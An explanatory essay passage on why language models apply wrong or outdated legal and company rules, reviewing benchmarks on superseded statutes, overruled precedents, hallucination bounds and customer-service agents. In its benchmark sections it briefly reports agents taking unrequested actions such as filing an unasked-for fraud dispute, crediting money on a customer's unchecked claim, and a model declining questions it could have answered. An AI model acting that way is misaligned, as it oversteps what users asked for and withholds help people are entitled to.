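Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, counted such substitutions directly. China's Civil Code replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, inheritance and other matters in 2021. The researchers collected 51,956 civil judgments issued from 2022 to 2024, half of which applied the Code and half the earlier statutes. They gave models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and asked which provisions applied. The score for each case was

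provisions that the model and the court both cited in the same version ÷ provisions that either of them cited.

All nine models scored above 0.70 on cases under the new law and below 0.25 on cases under the old law. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.820 on new-law cases and 0.014 on old-law cases, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.701 and 0.237. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from citing the new Code in cases governed by earlier law.

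The models seemed to have learned the law they failed to apply. Given a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from, they answered correctly 88% to 100% of the time. They also scored above 80% on questions about when each law applies, though there were only 16. A reminder to consider the timing of events and whether a law is retroactive raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 0.237 to 0.416 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.135 to 0.474, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 0.113. A deployer could easily add such a reminder to its standing instructions, but Huang and colleagues tested it only on old-law cases, so it might make models apply old law too often in other cases.

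The gap is smaller for newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.406 on old-law cases and 0.688 on new-law cases at its low reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.323 on old-law cases and 0.717 on new-law cases at its highest setting. More reasoning did not reliably help, since GPT-5.6 Sol's old-law score fell to 0.329 at its highest setting.

This bias is the reverse of the one that makes a model repeat the old section 574b. The Civil Code had been in force for years when the providers trained these models, so the training text probably covered the new law more than the old. The long-standing guidelines in TempoMed-Bench may have had the same advantage.

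### Which date counts

A text pattern can find the dates in a question but can't decide which one the date filter should use. That is enough for questions written around a single legally decisive date. Real disputes can stretch over years, as in Huang and colleagues' example of a guarantee given in 2016 that reaches a court in 2023. The law in force at the time of the relevant events usually applies, but China's Supreme People's Court has set out exceptions. For instance, the Civil Code can govern earlier events if it fills a gap in the old law or better protects the parties' rights. A filter set to 2016 would discard the Civil Code provision that such an exception requires.

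*Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes LegalSearch-R1, a system that uses a language model to extract the relevant dates and keeps every provision that was in force at some point in that period. In an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004, it retrieved the old Inheritance Law, under which an audio-recorded will could not override a notarised one. Systems without this date filter applied the Civil Code and reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers also trained the system by rewarding correct answers to questions from different periods, and it learned to put dates in its searches. On one set of test questions, it made 502 dated queries, while comparable search systems made between 97 and 227.

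The filter also needs an accurate archive of old versions, because models do not reliably identify which version applied on a given date. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave models the name of a Chinese statute and a date, and asked which version was in force. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash each answered correctly about 60% of the time, and extended reasoning changed their accuracy by little more than a percentage point.

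Where no official archive exists, someone has to work each amendment into the previous text. Language models often make mistakes at this too. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work by Prior and others in which models produced an exactly correct text in 50% of cases after a single amendment and 21% after a chain of amendments. The filter would not catch an error in the archive, because the faulty text would carry the correct dates.

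### How much the version matters

Cymbler and colleagues report the largest improvement from filtering by date, in a test on French tax law. The tax code changes almost every year. For example, the standard corporate rate in article 219 fell in steps from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% in 2022. Across eleven models, average accuracy was 3.0% without retrieval, 2.7% with retrieval from current law only, and 98.3% with retrieval from an archive of all versions.

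The two low figures are largely a result of how the researchers chose their questions. They dropped every question that any of the models had answered correctly from stored knowledge in four attempts, and for 208 of the remaining 209, the current text did not contain the answer. The 98.3% is more informative, but it measures only how well a system can look up a number. The questions ask for a value on a given date, and 84% of them name the article that contains it. In the German cases, the model must also apply the rule to a set of facts, and its reasoning often had flaws even with the right version.

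Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, started from court decisions instead of amendments, which gives a better idea of how often the version matters. They found that 50.7% of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite law that has since changed. They then gave 13 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) 1,670 cases with the sections the court had relied on, once as they stood on the date of the decision and once in their current form. Three model judges graded the answers from 0 to 10 by the rules of the Thai bar examination.

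Using the current text lowered the score by 0.25 points when a section had been amended and by 0.79 when it had been repealed, which left the model with no text for it. In 428 of the amended cases, the amendment had changed the rule at issue, and using the current text lowered the score by 0.45 points. It did not lower the score in the other 331, where only the wording had changed.

The length of an amendment was a poor guide to its effect. An amendment to section 116 of the Thai Bankruptcy Act changed little more than a cross-reference, yet it removed the protection for certain people who had bought property in good faith.

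These losses are much smaller than the German and French results would suggest. In the amended cases, using the correct version raised agreement with the court's verdict by only 1.6 percentage points. Prior et al. and Cymbler et al. selected questions whose answer depends on the version, whereas many ordinary disputes have the same outcome under either version. Weak legal reasoning may also have hidden part of the effect. The best of the 13 models scored only 5.75 with the correct version, and the stronger models' scores fell the most with the wrong one, by up to 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law.

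By November 2026, the best model on the benchmark's leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 7.78 when it could search the law in force and 7.40 from stored knowledge. The leaderboard does not include a test with current text, so it doesn't show how much using the wrong version of the law would lower such a model's score.

The Thai benchmark also makes the simplifying assumption that the correct version of a law is the one in force on the day of the decision, although a court may have to apply the law from the time of the events. Some of its cases rest on laws that were no longer in force when the court ruled, and in those cases a filter based on the decision date could remove the law that the court applied.

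### Overruled precedents

In common-law systems such as that of the United States, an earlier judgment can bind later courts until a court overrules it by declaring that it should no longer be followed. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests for language models, explains that lawyers therefore check that a case is still "good law" before they cite it. A date filter cannot make this check from the text of the old judgment, which stays the same after a court overrules it. The archive needs an end date for the precedent, which comes from a later opinion.

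In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested whether models can identify the earlier cases a decision overrules. They used 236 US Supreme Court decisions that expressly overruled earlier cases. Given the full text of each decision, typically about 17,600 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named every overruled case for 73.31% of the decisions and GPT-5 for 71.19%.

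Some answers were incomplete, such as a response that included only one of the two precedents *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled. Others were impossible, as when the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave a 1925 case as the one overruled by a 1914 decision.

The researchers also named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. GPT-5 correctly said yes for 75.42% of the pairs but wrongly said no for 55 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right for 42.37% and answered "unknown" for 131 pairs. When the researchers asked instead whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models were right every time, but they needed only to compare the years. The test had no yes-or-no questions about precedents that a decision cites without overruling, so it does not measure how often a model would wrongly confirm that a valid precedent had been overruled.

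The models named the overruled cases less accurately for older decisions. GPT-5 scored 82.47% on decisions since 1954 but 35.29% on those from 1810 to 1881, though there were only 17 decisions in the earlier period. Prior and colleagues describe the dataset as a test of recency bias. Since the models were given the overruling opinion, unfamiliar legal language and citation styles could equally explain the decline.

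These models date from mid-2025. If a deployer had used either of the two best models to record overruled cases in an archive, the entries for more than a quarter of the overruling decisions would have been missing or incorrect.

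## Why rare cases go wrong

A model with a complete archive of dated statutes would still encounter rare cases, which are situations or combinations of conditions that seldom or never appear in its training data.

### Three kinds of rarity

Some facts appear once in the training text or not at all, such as a birth date in a local obituary or a clause in one cooperative's articles requiring a signed application. A model can't work out these facts from anything else it has learned.

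In other cases the model has learned the rule, but the user's situation involves a condition that most text on the rule leaves out. A page on hardship objections may give the usual deadline but not the exception for a tenant whose landlord never mentioned the right to object. A model that learned the rule from such pages will tell this tenant that it is too late. (GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, missed a condition of this sort, an income limit for childcare support.)

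A rare case can also be a new combination of familiar conditions. For example, a tenant might object at the first hearing, win, and still have to pay the court costs because he was slow to give his reasons.

New combinations are common because there are so many of them. Suppose the answer to a tenant's question depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the landlord's letter mentioned the right to object, whether the tenant is ill and whether another flat is available. Each condition doubles the number of possible cases, so ten of them give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Suppose also that each condition takes its unusual value in 10% of cases, independently of the others. The cases then divide up like this:

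| Unusual conditions in the case | Possible combinations | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 34.9% |
| One | 10 | 38.7% |
| Two | 45 | 19.4% |
| Three or more | 968 | 7.0% |

The 56 combinations in the first three rows cover 93% of tenants. The other 7%, or one tenant in 14, fall in the last row, which has 968 combinations. A thousand published cases would include only about 70 from that row, leaving roughly 900 of its combinations with no examples. Real conditions are not independent, so some combinations would be more common than in this example and others would be impossible, but most would still have little or no text about them.

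If each condition has a separate effect, a model that has learned the effects of ten conditions can work out the answers for all 1,024 combinations, including those it has no example of. The risk comes from conditions that change each other's effects. For example, a landlord can normally refuse a late objection, but not if his letter left out the right to object. Ten conditions form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and a text that explains each condition well may leave out the pair that decides the case.

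### Estimating how many cases are new

A deployer usually can't search the provider's training text, but it can count the questions in its own log. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which builds on an idea of Alan Turing's, uses such a count to estimate how often something new will turn up:

chance that the next question is of an unseen type ≈ N₁ / N,

where N is the number of questions in the log and N₁ is the number of types that appear in it exactly once. If the housing advice service has logged 1,000 questions and 120 types came up once, the chance is 120/1,000, or 12%.

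To see why this works, take one question out of the log and look for its type among the other 999. For 120 of the 1,000 questions, the type is no longer there. If each question takes a turn as the "next" one, 12% of them are therefore new. In symbols, if type i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of N₁/N is

Σ pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1),

which is exactly the expected probability that a question will be of a type missing from a log of N − 1 questions.

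*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) cites proofs that the estimate's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. For 1,000 questions, 1/√N is about three percentage points, not counting the constants and logarithmic factors in the proofs.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a type. If the service sorts its questions into "rent", "deposit" and "eviction", hardly any type will appear only once, and the estimate will be close to zero. If it treats every different wording as a new type, the estimate will be close to 100%. A sensible type groups questions that share the conditions that determine the answer, and only someone who knows tenancy law can identify those conditions. The estimate also doesn't identify the missing types or show whether the model would get them wrong. Working out how many answers someone has to check to find a rare failure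 is a separate calculation.

Good-Turing estimation assumes that the questions are independent and that their distribution stays the same. If a tenant asks the same odd question three times, those questions aren't independent. That type of question no longer counts as seen once, so the estimate is too low.

Input shift breaks the second assumption, that new questions follow the same pattern as the log. Suppose a new housing subsidy accounts for 20% of next month's questions and nobody has asked about it before. If the other 80% follow the old pattern, the chance of an unseen type is 0.8 × 12% + 20% = 29.6%, more than double the 12% estimated from the log. Concept drift, as with the email objection, may not change the count.

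### One-off facts in the training text

Kalai and Vempala applied the same estimate to a model's training text to explain hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Suppose, for example, that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text give a date that appears there only once. By Good-Turing, about 20% of the birthday statements in further similar text would concern dates that the model has not seen. A model that predicts text well must therefore reserve about 20% of its probability for such statements. But each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and the model cannot determine the right one from the training text. Nearly all of the reserved probability therefore goes to wrong dates, and about 20% of the birthday statements the model generates are false.

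The step from predicting well to reserving probability relies on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated in this sense if the statements it generates with a given probability occur about that often, on average, in real text. With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets, Kalai and Vempala show that

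hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. This version also assumes that, after training, no unseen statement is more likely to be true than another, and that all have the same expected frequency in the text. *Innovation*, a mathematical analysis from 2026, examines what happens without the assumption about frequency: the 2026 analysis shows that the guarantee then weakens as the training text grows and eventually becomes empty.

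In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to models that answer questions and to training text that includes some "I don't know" responses. They compared two tasks, producing a valid answer and judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can be used as a judge by accepting every answer it assigns more than a certain probability. They proved that the rate of generated errors is at least about twice the rate of judging errors, minus a term for miscalibration and another that is small when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore also generate false birthdays.

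For questions whose answers follow no pattern, their result is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ is the miscalibration. With s = 20%, E = 364 and δ = 0, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% for a million training examples and at least 18.9% for a billion. The paper's summary, that a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% appear once, therefore holds only approximately and for very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to s, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

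Both results describe ideal conditions, with error-free training text and an unchanging world. They apply to calibrated base models. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained further on good answers. The earlier paper does not consider abstention. The later one counts "I don't know" as valid, but a model that always declined would no longer match its training text and so would not be calibrated. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that used a fixed database of answers and a calculator, and declined everything else, would never hallucinate.

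Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They trained simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on film records listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of training records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is half of what the birthday argument suggests, but it is compatible with the bound because the models also became less calibrated.

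They then trained T5 and GPT-2, two families of small, older language models, on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut T5-Small's hallucinations by about 40%. Late repetition increased hallucinations in GPT-2, but early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. The journal's reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, whose theory the experiments tested. Repetition has a drawback when the text is about rules, which can change, because extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia made Pythia reproduce that version best.

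*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the documents in ordinary training text that mention both the people, places or things in a question and those in its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data. The count is approximate, since a document can mention a person and a city without saying that the person was born there. *CoLoTa* (2025), a set of questions about rarely mentioned subjects, describes the link between document count and accuracy as causal as well as correlational.

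### From birthdays to rules

A legal rule is partly arbitrary. A reader could not deduce from the rest of the German Commercial Code that an auditor's liability ended at €1 million rather than €1.5 million. If that figure appeared once in a model's training text, it would be much like a person's birthday, though easier to guess because legislators tend to choose round numbers. Applying the cap to a loss of €1.2 million, however, follows a pattern that the model can learn from thousands of other caps. Kalai and Vempala exclude such patterns from their argument. They give the example of arithmetic and see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on it.

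The bound is also uninformative for many questions people ask about rules. A question such as whether an email is a valid objection has only one wrong answer, so E = 1 and the second term subtracts 200 percentage points, which makes the bound negative. A model that has never seen the rule may still guess wrong half the time, but the theorem for arbitrary facts does not guarantee this. The theorem is most relevant to amounts, dates, names and section numbers, which have many plausible wrong values.

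Models make mistakes on patterns as well as on one-off facts. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three each time, although counting works the same way for every word. The researchers attribute the error to the model's design, which splits words into chunks instead of letters. Models have also been notorious for inventing book and article references, even though these usually appear in several places, so a fact can be common in the training text and still come out wrong.

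*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested how well models handle changed rules by altering one assumption behind a familiar task. Addition in base 9, where 7 + 5 is written 13, would be an example. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the study tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 such tasks. These models, all long since replaced, did substantially worse on the altered versions, although a separate check usually showed that they had understood the changed assumption. They still mostly did better than chance.

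The survey concludes that the models relied on narrow procedures that transferred poorly to other tasks. That is plausible, and a model that learned a statute before it was amended faces a similar problem. But altered tasks may also be harder in themselves. Most people are slower and less accurate in base 9, even though they know how to add. The size of the drop in scores therefore doesn't show how much of it was due to rarity, and the scores above chance suggest that the models had learned part of the general method.

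### What newer models get right

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the hallucination paper, tests four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years a nineteenth-century politician was vice president. Kalai and colleagues first asked each question at the models' default settings, then tried a simple check in which the model answers twice, compares its two answers and declines if they disagree.

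The paper reports scores with and without a one-point penalty for each wrong answer. Subtracting the penalized score from the unpenalized score gives the share of wrong answers. The model declined all questions not counted as right or wrong. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
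| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

Obscure facts remained a problem for these models. Three of the four almost always answered, and two of those were wrong nearly as often as they were right. Claude Opus 4.5 had the fewest correct answers but declined a third of the questions. When instructed to guess if unsure, it raised its share of correct answers to 46%, so it had been declining some questions it could have answered correctly.

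The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also reduced correct answers by 3 to 13 points. It works because a model guessing a date tends to guess differently the second time. For the same reason, it would probably catch few answers based on superseded rules. If a model's training text overwhelmingly gives written form as the requirement under section 574b, the model will give that answer both times and pass the check.

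Kalai and colleagues attribute models' low rate of abstention to how developers test them. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every SimpleQA question and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

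The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for an error in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above t. With a threshold of 75%, an error loses 3 points. The four models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

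SimpleQA measures memory for facts, and its questions are not sorted by how often the answer appears in training text. It therefore shows that newer models still fail on obscure facts, but not how steeply their accuracy falls with rarity. It also provides little evidence about how models handle combinations of conditions, which the German statutory cases test better. When given the right sections, Claude Opus 4.5 did only slightly worse on cases that depended on several sections than on those that depended on one, which suggests that a strong model can often combine provisions once it has them. However, the gap was much wider for ChatGPT-5.2.

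### How far scale, reasoning and search can go

Rarity may well matter less as models and the systems around them improve. A search can find a rule that is on file only once, even if people have seldom written about it. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval reduced models' dependence on the number of relevant training documents. In the German post-cutoff cases, supplying the statute more than tripled Claude Sonnet 3.7's share of correct outcomes.

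Reasoning helps when a model has the information it needs but handles it badly. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out intermediate steps, reliably counted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" by spelling the word letter by letter. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign that the other model's failure came from the model itself, not from the rarity of the question. Similarly, a model that goes through ten legal conditions one at a time, as a lawyer does with a checklist, doesn't need to have seen that combination before. But more reasoning is not always better, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results on old Chinese law showed.

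OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article for general readers about the 2025 paper, argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, whatever a model's size or its ability to search and reason, because some questions have no available answer. This is true of an unlisted birthday, but the argument is weaker for law, where the state publishes the rules. It is stronger for a cooperative's articles that nobody has put online. Kalai and colleagues add that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. A model that finds nothing still scores better on most benchmarks by answering than by declining.

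Neither search nor reasoning can supply a fact that the user leaves out. A tenant who asks two weeks before the end of the notice period whether it is too late to object may not say that the landlord's letter omitted the right to object, because he doesn't know this matters. Even if the model retrieved both rules and reasoned perfectly, it would have to ask to see the letter to determine which one applies. Kalai and colleagues leave such hidden context out of their definition of an error, and they point out that the usual scoring gives a model no credit for asking.

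## Rules that belong to one organisation or field

An organisation's internal rules, like the landlord's letter, are often missing from a model's training data, even though they may decide thousands of cases a day. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents that learn from feedback in use, describes this as normal because organisations own knowledge that was never in the training set. Even published local rules, such as one airline's baggage fees, make up a tiny part of the text on their subject, so a model is more likely to have learned how airlines usually charge than what that airline charges.

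Local rules also use ordinary words in special senses. At one fictional online shop, built to test customer-service models, an "exchange" can only replace an item with another version of the same product. A customer can exchange a blue water bottle for a red one but not for a lamp. In the NBA, the American basketball league, an "exception" is a rule that lets a team go over the limit on its total pay to sign players.

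Some rules override or block others. American Airlines charges separate fees for overweight and oversized bags, but only the higher fee applies to a bag that is both. In another test, a fictional bank automatically rejects requests for a higher credit limit while the customer has a dispute open, so the agent has to settle the dispute before handling the credit limit, whichever the customer raises first.

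Local rules may also contradict common practice. A customer of the same bank loses a wallet and asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. A model that hasn't read those rules, or has misread them, will probably freeze the card because that is the obvious step.

### Applying a written rulebook

*RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models apply rules given in their input. It cites the case of a Canadian airline that had to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong guidance. The benchmark has 816 problems at three levels of difficulty, based on 95 rules from American Airlines' baggage policy, US income tax instructions and the NBA's rules on signing and trading players. Harder problems involve more bags, more tax forms, or more teams and players.

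A program calculated the correct amounts for the airline and tax problems. People familiar with the NBA's rules wrote the basketball cases. Each model received the case and the rules for its field. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct when the input contained no worked example.

| Model | Airline, easiest | Airline, hardest | NBA, easiest | NBA, hardest | Tax, easiest | Tax, hardest |
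|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 54 | 21 | 44 | 24 | 72 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 1 | 38 | 28 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 0 | 40 | 24 | 42 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 1 | 49 | 28 | 16 | 0 |

(The NBA scores aren't comparable with the others, because a model only had to answer "yes" when a deal was allowed.)

GPT-4o solved almost none of the easiest airline problems. It applied 62% of the rules they required and made few mistakes with those, but a single missed fee makes the total wrong. If a case needs 20 rules and a model applies each correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole case right 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

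In the airline problems, the rule that models most often failed to apply was that a bag both overweight and oversize incurs only the higher of the two fees. In one case, a bag weighed 98 pounds and measured 64 inches in length, width and height combined. The overweight fee was $200 and the oversize fee $30, and the model added them to get $230 instead of charging $200. In all three fields, most of the rules that models failed to apply hold only under certain conditions.

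Models also confused similar rules. In one case, an NBA team with a payroll below the salary cap wanted to sign a player. The model used the allowance for teams above the cap, which permits a first-year salary of about $12.8 million, when the correct one permits about $8.0 million. Models made arithmetic mistakes too, such as calculating 24% of $146,144 as $35,094.56, which is $20 too much. Letting them write and run short programs raised their scores considerably, but this doesn't correct the result when a model leaves a fee out of the program.

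Zhou and colleagues also report that no model applied an irrelevant rule to an airline or tax problem. Their method probably produced this result, because GPT-4o sorted each response into a form based on the correct calculation, and that form had no place for an extra fee.

Adding one solved problem to the input raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 2% to 32% on the easiest airline problems and o1-preview's from 21% to 46% on the hardest. Part of the difficulty was therefore seeing how the rules fit together, which a deployer can show with an example. On the harder NBA problems, however, an example often lowered accuracy. The six tested models all date from 2024, so these percentages are out of date, but later tests have found some of the same errors.

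### Customer-service agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by cancelling an order in a shop's database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in conversations at a fictional shop and a fictional airline. The team works at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents.

GPT-4 plays the customer from a script that the agent can't see. The agent has the company's policy in its instructions and tools for looking up and changing records. It passes if the database ends up in the one state that the policy and the customer's wishes allow, and if its messages give the customer the necessary information. An agent can still pass if it breaks the policy by processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm it.

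GPT-4o, the best of twelve models, completed 61.2% of the 115 retail tasks and 35.2% of the 50 airline tasks. Yao and colleagues examined 36 of its retail failures. In 55% of them, it gave the customer wrong or incomplete information or entered wrong details in a tool, for instance choosing the wrong lamp from the stock list. In 19%, it did only part of what the customer wanted, such as correcting the address on one order instead of all.

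The remaining quarter were wrong decisions about the rules. In one case, a customer wanted to exchange "a couple of items". Under the shop's policy the agent can use the exchange tool only once, so it has to list all the items first. GPT-4o exchanged one item straight away, and the customer could no longer exchange the other.

The researchers removed the policy to find out how much the agents relied on it. GPT-4o's retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so common sense about shops was enough for most of the tasks it could do. The airline's rules are less intuitive, with baggage allowances that depend on cabin and membership tier, and GPT-4o's score on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The older GPT-3.5 scored 10.8% on those tasks with the policy and 9.6% without it, so it made almost no use of the policy. A deployer that tests only cases in which its rules match common practice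 could easily miss that a model makes little use of them.

### Success over repeated trials

An agent that handles a request correctly once may fail when the next customer words it differently. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent trials of a task, averaged over the tasks. If the chance of success in each trial is p, then for that task

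pass^k = pᵏ.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.9⁸ = 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

Testers don't know p, so they run the task n times, count the successes c, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k trials contain no failure:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n. With nine successes in ten trials, there are 45 groups of eight and nine of them avoid the failure, so the estimate is 20%. With ten successes it is 100%. Over many repetitions, an agent with a true success rate of 90% averages 43%.

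The older measure pass@k gives the chance of at least one success in k trials. It suits programming, where tests can pick out the attempt that worked, but is less suited to customer service, where a customer gets only one attempt.

An agent that averages 90% has a pass^8 of 43% if every task is equally hard, but 90% if it always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. GPT-4o averaged 61.2% in retail, which would give a pass^8 of 2% if every task were equally hard. The measured figure was just under 25%, so it handled some tasks reliably. The difference matters because a deployer can have staff handle the kinds of request that always fail, but can't plan in the same way for failures scattered across all kinds.

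Repeated trials can also change which model scores higher. On the *Dev Set Leaderboard* of CAR-bench, another agent benchmark, GPT-5.2 averaged 68% in single trials and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 67%. Over three trials, GPT-5.2 fell to 53% and Claude Opus 4.6 to 58%.

### Faulty answer keys and later versions

Some of the early failures on τ-bench came from errors in the benchmark. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* leaderboard uses all 50 airline tasks and warns that 24 of them have known problems. In some, the answer key contradicts the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids it to cancel, so an agent that followed the policy failed the task. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26 tasks, and the best agent there scores 83.1%. The rise from GPT-4o's 35.2% therefore comes partly from better models and partly from the removal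 of faulty tasks.

*τ²-Bench* (2025) added a telecoms company whose customers also have tools, so the agent must guide them through steps it can't carry out itself. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), each task requires the agent either to refuse a request that breaks the policy or to carry out a permitted one correctly. An agent that always refuses or always complies will therefore fail. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the 2026 version, corrected airline, retail and telecoms tasks after outside audits, including one by Amazon.

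Recent models do well on these tests. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page, which collects scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on the telecoms tasks. In November 2026, the best of the 142 models on OpenRouter's *Benchmarks* page had a score of 80.0% on the τ²-Bench airline tasks. Agents now usually follow a short policy when it is in their instructions.

### A bank with its own handbook

Few companies can fit all their rules into an agent's instructions. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set in an invented bank, with 698 documents on its products, procedures and internal tools. The agent has to search these documents during the conversation, and it can use some tools only after finding them in a document. The average task depends on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. Without the documents, models solved about 2% of the 97 tasks, so knowledge of ordinary banking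 helped very little.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that models solved in a single trial, first when they searched the documents themselves through a command line and then when the researchers put the necessary documents in the input.

| Model | Searching | Documents supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.52 | 32.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.74 | 39.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.42 | 33.76 |
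| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.62 | 36.34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.72 | 33.25 |

Finding the right rules was a problem, but even when given those rules, all five models failed at least 60% of the tasks. This is partly because the scoring fails a whole task for one wrong step. An agent that got each tool call right 95% of the time would complete an average task about 61% of the time.

Shi and colleagues used language models to explain the failures and group them. In about 23% of failures, the agent searched inefficiently or made an unfounded assumption. When a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards. In another 14.5%, agents mishandled products that affect each other. One customer wanted the best interest rate on savings, and many agents recommended an account whose rate rises with a certain credit card, although another account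 paid more without the card. About 5% of failures came from taking steps in the wrong order, as with the credit limit and the open dispute.

In about 4%, the agent took the customer's word for something it should have checked. For example, an agent opened a dispute over a transaction, and the bank's system showed the dispute as still under review. When the customer then claimed that all the disputes had been approved and asked for the money, many agents credited it without checking.

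By May 2026, Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an update on the benchmark, put GPT-5.5 at 37.4% in single trials and 20.6% over four trials. The four-trial figure is about 50% higher than the best in the original paper, which was 13.4% for GPT-5.2 with a different search method. Sierra compares it with the 9.3% at launch and describes it as more than double. Sierra also found that many models took the right action and then added one nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as ordering a replacement card.

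Scores have risen further since. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard, lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%, so even the best model fails almost half the tasks. All three scores are higher than any model achieved in March when given the documents, which suggests that newer models are better at applying the rules as well as finding them. Corrections to the tasks may account for part of the gain. The bank's documents are also public now, so newer models may have been trained on them, an advantage they wouldn't have with a real company's handbook.

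### Moderation when the policy changes

A company's rules also change, and a content moderation model that learned the old rules from examples, rather than reading the current ones, can keep applying them. Suppose a cooking forum has let members sell used kitchen knives but bans such sales from 1 March. Its classifier was trained on posts that its moderators labelled, including 400 knife sales marked "allowed". On 1 March, the classifier still lets knife sales through, because those labels are the only policy it has learned.

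The moderators have to relabel or delete the 400 old knife sales marked "allowed", and then someone has to retrain the classifier. Adding 50 new ones marked "banned" isn't enough. If the old and new posts look alike, training will push the classifier towards a probability of 50/450, or about 11%, that such a post is banned.

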